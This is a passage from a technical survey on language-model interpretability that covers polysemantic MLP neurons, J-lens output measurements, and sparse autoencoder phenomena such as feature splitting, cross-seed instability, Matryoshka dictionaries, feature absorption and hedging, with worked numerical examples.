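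Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement. A researcher nudges the residual stream at one layer and records how the final layer changes in response. Averaging these responses over many positions and prompts gives a matrix J. If a neuron adds w, the final vector changes on average by about Jw. Multiplying this by U, the table of vectors that the model uses to score tokens, gives the neuron's average effect on each token:

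change in token scores ≈ U(Jw)

Suppose the vector for "ferry" is (1, 0), the vector for "bridge" is (0, 1), and the neuron's output vector w is (1, 0), which later layers turn into (0.2, 0.9) on average. The J-lens then gives 0.2 for "ferry" and 0.9 for "bridge", so the neuron mainly promotes "bridge". If we compared w directly with the two word vectors, the neuron would seem to promote "ferry" instead.

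The average can hide differences between passages. Later layers might turn w into (0.1, 1.7) in engineering texts and (0.3, 0.1) in dental ones. These also average to (0.2, 0.9), even though the neuron hardly promotes "bridge" in dental texts. Another weakness, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) point out in *Circuits Updates*, is that some token positions contribute very noisy measurements. Their improved J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can't show whether the network uses the same output differently in different passages.

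Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once (in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases). If a neuron stored river crossings and dentistry by adding their directions in w, it should promote both "ferry" and "filling" whenever it fires, even in a passage only about teeth. The low rate is therefore evidence against this kind of packing. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, which makes it more reasonable to give a neuron's output a single description.

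But this count includes neurons with unrelated inputs, such as the one that promotes "John". It may also include neurons that mix two directions unevenly. If w is 0.95 times a river direction plus 0.3 times a dentistry direction, nearly all of the most promoted tokens will be about rivers. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks contained many such neurons.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, reached a less tidy picture of neurons in the same Llama model, and in a small Gemma model. Their method searches for a direction close to a neuron's weight vector that strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. It then masks those tokens and searches again. They call the directions it finds vocabulary channels. To remove a channel with direction v (of length one) from a weight vector w, they subtract their overlap:

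new weights = w − (w · v)v

To test whether the channels describe real behaviour, a test set was built for each one: a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted the channel's description and 40 that didn't. Depending on the layer, the neuron fired significantly more on the matching texts for 46–71% of channels, compared with 33–49% for directions taken from SAEs and 17–25% for a random baseline. Removing one channel suppressed the neuron's response to the texts matching that channel without affecting its other responses.

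The number of channels doesn't measure how many jobs a neuron has, because the method ran 50 searches on every weight vector and the masking forces each search towards new words. But a response that can disappear without the others must have its own route into the neuron. The dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 also has separate routes, so having them doesn't make a neuron an arbitrary mixture. Avrahamy and colleagues could also stop an output vector from promoting one concept while it still promoted others. This conflicts with Shone and Dunlap's 1% only if those concepts are unrelated, which the removal doesn't measure.

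### How many neurons a prediction needs

If a network spreads its features across many mixed neurons, it should need many neurons even for a simple task. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, measuring performance as the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. Keeping the selected neurons and setting the rest to their averages should preserve the difference, while setting only the selected neurons to their averages should eliminate it. Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron at its average. If the selected neurons alone give 3.8, their faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95.

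About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Sets of SAE latents were about as small, so researchers don't need a learned dictionary to get a compact account of this task. However, a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons have only one job. The test sentences were about things like parents, athletes and secretaries, so a neuron that helped with plural subjects and also fired on toothache would do as well as one that only helped with plural subjects.

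Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raises a model's loss by 2.9%, measured across all its predictions. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. By inneratom-ai's calculation, this rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit on loss.

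The rise in loss is small but not negligible. If the original loss is 2, a rise of 2.9% means the probability the model gives to the correct token typically falls by about 5.6%. The damage to a few rare predictions can also be much greater than the average.

inneratom-ai tested 17 dense models, which have one MLP per layer, and six mixtures of experts. In every dense family the share of neurons needed fell with size, but the number rose.

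| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because they had to preserve one choice between two verb forms, while these models had to preserve their predictions on general text. Neither number measures how many neurons have one job. If a larger model replaces one neuron for cars with several for particular kinds of car, more neurons may fire on a passage about a car even though each is more specific. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test the 90% estimate directly.

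### Routing and the choice of text

In a mixture-of-experts model, neurons may look more selective than they would on the full range of text. Suppose a neuron would respond to both rivers and dentistry, but the router sends nearly all dental passages to other experts. Recordings from normal use will then show the neuron responding almost only to rivers. It does one job in the working model, but its selectivity comes partly from the routing.

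*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared experts in mixture-of-experts models with dense MLPs using k-sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from only k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the concept has something close to its own neuron. The paper found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and that the gap widened when the router used a smaller share of the experts. Cammarata, by contrast, found dense models and mixtures of experts roughly similar.

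inneratom-ai noticed that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixtures of experts, grouping the same tokens by similarity, with a standard clustering method instead of the router, made the neurons look almost as selective. This suggests that much of the apparent selectivity comes from examining a neuron on a narrow range of tokens. inneratom-ai has not repeated the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token, so the same objection may not apply to Tigges and colleagues' results.

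The choice of text matters in dense models too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the descriptions still hold for random words, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The concern is reasonable because an audit can only find the jobs that neurons do on the texts it uses. Avrahamy and colleagues, for instance, recorded neurons on 2 million tokens. A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens has about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of that size, while a corpus of 10 billion tokens would contain it about 100 times. A small sample could easily miss the mixtures of rare features that superposition predicts.

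### A statistical index of polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, calculate a score instead of relying on a person or a language model to decide how many jobs a unit has. For each channel (a neuron applied at every position in the image) in ResNet-50, an image classifier, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, turned them into vectors with CLIP and grouped the vectors into two to five clusters. Three scores measure how well separated the clusters are (S), how closely they match the image labels (Q), and how much better each cluster fits its best text description than the next best (D).

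They compare each score with the values it takes on data without real structure. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those values, the calibrated separation score is

Ŝ = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = (S − μ) / σ

They do the same for Q and D and multiply the three results. A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a channel at chance on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125. Because the results are multiplied, a channel needs good scores on all three measures to come close to 1.

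One of the three baselines looks faulty. Gupta and Kumar rotate all the vectors together to remove any real structure from S, but a rotation doesn't change the distances between them. The clusters should therefore stay just as well separated, and Ŝ should be near 0.5 for every channel. Yet they report that Ŝ alone perfectly distinguishes real channels from the baseline in the later of the two layers they tested, so that difference probably has another cause. The ranking of channels was also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and D values from two versions of CLIP's text encoder correlated at only 0.21.

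Even a well-calibrated index would measure polysemanticity without explaining it. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron would probably score highly, because photographs of spiders and pictures of printed words form distinct clusters with clear names. Channels in the later layer of ResNet-50 scored higher than those in the earlier one, which Gupta and Kumar attribute partly to superposition. But shared abstractions could also become more common in later layers, and the index can't distinguish between the two explanations. Gupta and Kumar also swapped patches in the images to confirm that the clusters affect ten high-scoring channels, but this test shows only what activates a channel, not how later layers use it.

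### How much incidental sharing is left

The language-model audits agree more than their definitions do, though each could pass a different kind of mixture.

| Audit | What counts as one job | Result | A mixture that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Related inputs at one pole, mainly strong ones | About 90% of poles | Unrelated jobs at opposite poles, or at weak activations |
| Tigges and colleagues | Similar causes and effects in the network | Most neurons have one mode or one dominant mode | A rare second mode |
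| Shone and Dunlap | No unrelated concepts in the same output | Two at once in about 1% of cases or fewer | Unrelated inputs with one output, or a weak second concept |

Arbitrary mixtures of two common concepts at similar strength therefore seem to be rare among the strong activations of MLP neurons, probably a few per cent or less in the models tested. If such mixtures were widespread, at least one of these counts should have found many of them, because someone reading a neuron's top passages would see two subjects, and someone reading its output vector would see two sets of tokens. The agreement would be more convincing if the studies were more independent, since Cammarata also co-wrote the circuit study.

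The audits provide much less evidence about rare concepts and weak activations. They also don't show that neurons with one job usually represent shared abstractions, since a chain of related concepts can pass all three counts. A feature spread across many neurons could go uncounted even if each neuron has a clear main job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, single neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which activations vary most.

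## Feature splitting: when a larger dictionary divides a concept

SAEs can recover features that spread across many neurons, but the latents they learn depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. A real abstraction with subtypes also splits, so splitting alone does not show that the broad latent was a mixture.

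### One latent for base64, then three

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described splitting in SAEs they trained on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. An SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and one with 16,384 had many more.

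One of the three features fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third was harder to explain until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It fired on strings that encode ordinary text. Its top examples contained pieces that decoded to readable characters, while the other two features' top examples did not.

The letter and digit latents promote largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives much lower scores to digits. This is probably because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is not followed by another. The split therefore reflects a real difference in which tokens come next.

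The pattern continued at a larger scale in Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, where one San Francisco latent in a dictionary of one million latents became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million. Bricken and colleagues found that latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so these families don't always form trees.

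### Why the training objective favours splitting

Suppose each base64 token adds 3 units along a general base64 direction and 4 units along a perpendicular direction for its subtype (letters or digits). An SAE could have one latent for base64 and one for each subtype. Two latents would then fire on each token, with activations of 3 and 4, for a sparsity penalty of 7λ.

The SAE could instead drop the general latent and use one latent for "base64 letters" and another for "base64 digits", each pointing along the diagonal between its two directions. By Pythagoras, the active latent's value is 5. The copy is just as accurate, but the penalty falls to 5λ. The split also helps the many recent SAEs that use TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations instead of penalising their total, because one latent is active instead of two. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a case with two latents, that both kinds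 of sparsity favour such solutions over separate latents when the copies are equally accurate.

If a dictionary has only one latent for both diagonals, the best direction for it lies halfway between them and leaves a squared error of 8 out of 25. A second latent removes this error. The broad latent and its narrow replacements can therefore come from the same activations in an unchanged network.

### What a split says about the broad latent

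The same numbers could arise from incidental sharing. Suppose river passages add 4 units along a river direction and dental passages add 4 along a dentistry direction, while both activate our mixed neuron, which adds 3 units along its output vector. A small dictionary would again learn one broad latent, and a larger one would learn two. So the split shows only that the network's activations differ between the two subjects, as they must for the network to predict both well.

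In both examples, the directions of the new latents have a cosine of 9/25, or 0.36, because they share the component of 3 units. If the cosine were zero, they would share no component, and an SAE would have been unlikely to merge them unless the features were correlated (merging correlated features is called feature hedging). But the shared component might be a property that the network uses or merely the output of a mixed neuron, so we need to know what it does. The base64 component should help predict base64 tokens after both letters and digits, while the mixed neuron's output might help only in river passages.

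Measuring whether the new latents have the same effect is difficult. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by their directions, by when they activate and by how removing them changes the output. They prove that two latents can have the same direction but never activate together, or always activate together but have perpendicular directions.

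In an idealised model of a split, a parent latent and its children all have the same direction, and the children divide the parent's inputs between them. If a child accounts for a quarter of the parent's mean squared activation, the similarity between its activations and the parent's is √(1/4), or 0.5. Two children have an activation similarity of zero because they never fire on the same input. Their causal similarity is also zero, because that measure compares the effects of removing each latent from the same input, and at least one of the removals always has no effect. We therefore have to compare the children's effects across different inputs, or we would conclude that latents with the same function have nothing in common.

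Latents that do the same job need not promote the same words. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives the example of copying, where a latent can support one operation while the context supplies the value to copy. Raw token scores can also be misleading. Bricken and colleagues found two latents, in separately trained models, that fired on the journal abbreviation "pone" with a correlation of 0.98. Both promoted the full stop that comes next, but their scores across the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated because nearly all the other scores were noise.

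### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary also contains latents that did not come from splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching to tell the two kinds apart. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent made the smaller SAE's reconstructions more accurate, it carried information that the SAE had lacked. If it made them less accurate, it duplicated information already in the SAE and should replace an old latent instead.

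Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used the cosine between latents' directions as a guide, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had cosines of about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's error was 13% higher. Small dictionaries therefore miss some concepts entirely, as well as describing others too broadly.

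Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they combined concepts instead of dividing one. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

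To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. They call this a meta-SAE and its entries meta-latents. The first SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

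The meta-latents explained 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions. In another test, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough.

Meta-latents are candidates for the shared component. If two narrow latents both use a meta-latent for German, they have something in common that we can test. But the 45% of variance that the meta-latents leave unexplained could include whatever is specific to Einstein, so these results don't show that the narrow latents are only combinations of meta-latents.

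Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the narrowest latents are closest to the network's true features, and that the latents in a small dictionary summarise clusters of those features. On this view, "base64 digits" is basic and "base64" is a summary. The meta-SAE results fit the opposite view, that "base64 digits" is a compound of "base64" and "digits". Training a dictionary only to reconstruct activations cannot show which view is right, because dictionaries that match either view can produce the same reconstruction.

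### Different seeds, different latents

If a dictionary revealed the network's own divisions, retraining it should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

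By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on an MLP of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these latents were still meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. Overlap fell as the dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries did not converge on one list of features.

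Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Removing the unstable latents raised the model's prediction loss much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable latents fire less often.

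The unstable latents were more often about fragments of words. As a group they spanned fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were much the same from run to run. The SAEs had found the same region of activation space but divided it differently. In a synthetic test with 20 true features confined to a plane, the SAEs likewise recovered the plane but not the individual features.

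Recurrence is therefore useful evidence about a split. If "base64 letters" and "base64 digits" appear in nearly every run, the boundary between them probably reflects structure in the activations. If each run divides base64 differently, we should trust the broader base64 grouping more than any particular division of it. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, where almost no latents were stable, although automated descriptions of them could still score well. But recurrence doesn't show that the network uses the division, because every run has the same bias towards sparse solutions. Stability also depends on the kind of SAE. At a similar sparsity to TopK SAEs, those with the older sparsity penalty had 81% stable latents but explained 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for TopK.

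### When the feature is a curve

Some concepts have no natural parts to divide into. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, colours, temperatures and years along curves and surfaces. When they moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the probabilities of related outputs also changed gradually, so the network appears to use the whole curve.

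An SAE covers a curve with latents that each respond to a stretch of it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed this for points on a circle, which SAEs covered with 4, 8 or 24 latents. The finer coverings had slightly lower loss. To see why, suppose the latents are evenly spaced and the two nearest ones reconstruct each point exactly. The average total activation is then 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. A real encoder can only approximate this. Still, the penalty on total activation keeps falling as the pieces get smaller, even though the circle has no subtypes.

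The circle has no natural boundaries between pieces, so two training runs can divide it in different places. Comparing directions may not reveal this. With 8 latents in each run, every latent lies within 22.5° of one from the other run, a cosine of at least 0.92, so they all match at a threshold of 0.7. For features that curve through more dimensions, latents from the two runs can fail to match. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability between runs.

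Curves also weaken the test based on the directions of the new latents, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions even though they belong to one feature. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover which latents belonged to days, colours or temperatures, similarity of direction did not work well. Patterns of which latents tended to fire together, and which tended not to, worked better. For calendar years, many of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone who saw a last-digit latent fire on 1917, 1967 and 2007 might take it for an arbitrary mixture.

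Splitting a curve could also leave fewer latents for other features. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one common continuous feature took up so much of a dictionary of 100 million latents that the SAE found only 3 million features. We don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. In toy data where a continuous feature also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped dividing it early.

### Matryoshka SAEs keep the broad latent

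Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective so that broad and narrow latents can coexist. Their SAE contains nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls. For Gemma-2-2B, they used the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Each of these has to copy the activations without help from the later latents, and the loss adds up their errors:

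loss = error with the first 2,048 + error with the first 6,144 + … + error with all 65,536

Suppose base64 had ten equally common subtypes instead of two, and the smallest dictionary had room for one base64 latent. A latent for the general direction would leave a squared error of 16 on every token. A latent for a single subtype would leave no error on that subtype but 21.8 on each of the others, an average of 19.6. The general latent is better, so it takes the early place and later latents can add the subtypes. (The very best direction leans slightly towards all ten subtypes.)

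With 40 latents active per token on average, the Matryoshka SAE needed about one latent to capture which letter a word starts with, while a standard SAE needed three. It also reduced absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover, and was better at removing one concept without disturbing others. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

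The broad latents in a Matryoshka SAE are not necessarily abstractions the network uses. Training assigns the early latents to whatever reduces reconstruction error most, which favours common concepts with strong activations. A rare abstraction may therefore get no early latent even if the network relies on it, while a group of features that merely overlap may get one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same latents recur in each training run.

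### Is there a right level of description?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide activation space, not as the list of features the model uses. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether "base64" or "base64 digits" is the real feature, since they describe the same activations at different levels of detail.

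But how a network uses its activations can favour one level over another. Suppose a later neuron promotes capital letters after full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but not after commas. The right level for explaining that behaviour is "mark that ends a sentence". A latent for all punctuation is too broad, and separate latents for each mark don't show what three of them have in common. An interchange intervention could test this. Swapping the relevant component between a full stop and a question mark should have little effect on the promotion of capital letters, while swapping it between a full stop and a comma should have a large effect.

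This reply works for one behaviour at a time. The base64 latents all promote more base64, but the digit latent also discourages another digit. The network therefore uses both the general concept and the subtype, and a dictionary that kept only one level would be incomplete. Researchers also have to decide how large a difference in effect should count, because a fine enough measurement will find some difference between almost any two subtypes.

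## Feature absorption and hedging: when the dictionary misreports what is shared

When a larger dictionary divides a broad latent's concept, the broad latent may keep firing on most of its cases but stop on a few, because a more specific latent encodes its content there instead. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it can make the network's representation of a concept look inconsistent when it isn't. Small dictionaries tend to have the opposite problem, feature hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated features that the network represents separately.

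### How absorption lowers the penalty

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along one direction and "is the word 'short'" along another. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has a strength of 1 when it is present. The word "sun" has only the first feature, while "short" has both.

An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs both words perfectly. On "short", both latents fire at 1, so the L1 penalty (the sum of the activations, before multiplying by λ) is 2. The SAE can lower the penalty to √2, or about 1.41, by turning the specific latent's direction halfway towards the general one, to (0.71, 0.71). That latent can then reconstruct "short" by itself with an activation of 1.41, because 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1 along each direction.

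| Dictionary | Word | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "sun" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate | "short" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | "sun" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | "short" | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

This absorption requires the SAE's encoder and decoder to differ. The general latent's encoder must compute the strength of "starts with S" minus the strength of "short", which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short", while its decoder still outputs only "starts with S". The specific latent's encoder responds only to "short", but its decoder outputs both features.

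Absorption also depends on a hierarchy between the features. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so the latent for "short" can include the "starts with S" direction without ever adding it where it doesn't belong. If the two features were independent, the same latent would add the general direction by mistake whenever the specific feature appeared alone.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They trained an SAE with four latents on data built from four perpendicular features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one specific feature could appear only together with a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific feature was present. The latents for the other two features stayed correct.

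Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, the specific latent supplied a fixed amount of it and the general latent supplied the rest. With both features at 1, the general latent fired at 0.22. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent did not fire. A variant of the TopK SAE also showed absorption.

If every word starting with S had its own latent, the general latent would never need to fire, and the concept would have split completely. A real dictionary has such latents for only some words, so the words on which the general latent fails to fire depend on which ones have their own. Someone looking for a rule in these exceptions may well find one that has nothing to do with the network.

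### The first-letter experiments

To find absorption in a language model, researchers need to know where a general latent should fire, which is easy to determine for spelling. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with examples like "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that detects the letter directly from the activations, on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. The probe shows whether the activations contain the first-letter information, independently of the SAE.

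They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, using those with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs matched the probes. In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it catches, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of that word, fired instead.

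Latent 1085's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it wrote a similar amount of "starts with S" into the residual stream. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. After the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction was removed, ablating the latent had almost no effect. The model was therefore using the spelling component, and the rest of what the latent wrote about "short" hardly mattered for this task.

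To measure how often absorption happens, they first had to allow for harmless splitting. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for capital L and lowercase l. They counted an extra latent as part of the main detector if adding it raised the detector's F1 score by more than 0.03. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the probe identified its first letter correctly, none of the main latents fired, and one other latent clearly had the largest effect when ablated. That latent's direction also had to have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

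absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classified correctly

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active per token. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents take over together. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then attention has moved information about the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect.

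In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents tended to miss many words, though they were usually right when they fired. Allowing more latents to fire helped them catch more words but also made them fire on more wrong ones.

Absorption also affects concepts other than spelling. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model does not represent "Lily" as a female name, even though both dictionaries were trained on the same model.

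### Scoring partial absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, replaced the yes-or-no measure with a score for each word. Let M be the amount that the main latents write along the probe's direction and A the amount that other latents write along it. If the main latents supply less than the activations contain, the score is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

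Otherwise it is zero. In the example of partial absorption above, the general latent supplies 0.22 and the specific latent supplies the other 0.78, so the score is 0.78. The original measure would record no absorption, because the general latent still fires.

The new score works in every layer because it doesn't need ablation, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed component. Its default settings also don't require an absorbing latent to be especially similar to the probe, so many small accidental overlaps could raise the score.

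Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption increased only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs but more in every other design. It decreased as more latents were active. Using SAEBench's tests, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a standard one, both with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token. This difference is probably too large to come only from details of the scoring.

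Not everyone uses the word in the same way. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, speak of absorption when a dictionary represents a family such as apple, banana and pear by a shared "fruit" direction and drops the differences. Suppose k members of the family are active at once, the part specific to each has length α, and every active latent costs λ. One latent per member costs kλ, while a single fruit latent costs λ plus an error of kα². The fruit latent is cheaper when

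λ > α²k / (k − 1)

If only one member is active, using the fruit latent never lowers the sparsity penalty, so this account doesn't explain why a latent for "starts with S" fails to fire on "short".

In one of their experiments, on the small model Pythia-160M, adding a family's shared direction to the residual stream raised the score of the category's name by the same median amount as adding a member's direction did. We would expect this if the members' directions contain the general one.

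### How hedging mixes two features

Suppose an SAE has only one latent to cover both rivers and boats. The network represents the two features along perpendicular unit vectors, each with strength 1 when present. Rivers appear in 25% of passages. Boats appear in 60% of passages with a river and 10% of those without.

If the latent fires at 1 whenever there is a river, what should it write to make the copy as accurate as possible? The decoder's fixed offset can supply the average boat value in passages without a river, which is 0.1. The latent should then add the difference:

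boat component = P(boats | river) − P(boats | no river) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

The best "river" latent adds a full unit of river and half a unit of boat. This lowers the squared error for boats to 0.128, from 0.174 for a pure river latent with the best fixed offset. The boat component would be zero if boats were equally common with and without rivers, and negative if they were rarer with rivers.

In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in SAEs with a single latent. When the two features were independent, the latent represented only the first. When the second feature appeared only with the first, in 20% of the first's occurrences, the latent included it about a quarter as strongly as the first. (The formula gives a fifth for an encoder that responds only to the first feature, but in these SAEs the encoder mixed in the second as well.) When the second feature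 was less likely to appear with the first than without it, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

Chanin and colleagues found that a high enough sparsity penalty could remove the mixing for weakly correlated features. If the encoder of our river latent also responds to boats, the latent will fire on boats at sea, which adds to the penalty. A stronger penalty didn't help when the second feature never appeared alone or when the correlation was negative, because mixing then doesn't make the latent fire more often.

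Someone inspecting the river latent would see it fire most strongly on passages with both rivers and boats, and promote words about both. They might reasonably describe it as a latent for river transport. The network's own directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped in a similar way in Prieto and colleagues' word experiment, but here the dictionary creates the overlap.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further. They also trained a copy without the additions on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, part of their decoder directions should move into the new latents. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new latents' directions and subtracted the shift along random directions.

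They found much more hedging in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In one case they added a single latent, which fired on the code that loads style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such code. It had apparently been representing part of the style-sheet feature.

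### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix features together if too few latents can fire at once. The average number of latents active per token is called L0, and researchers often choose it to balance sparsity against accurate reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that this choice also affects which features an SAE learns.

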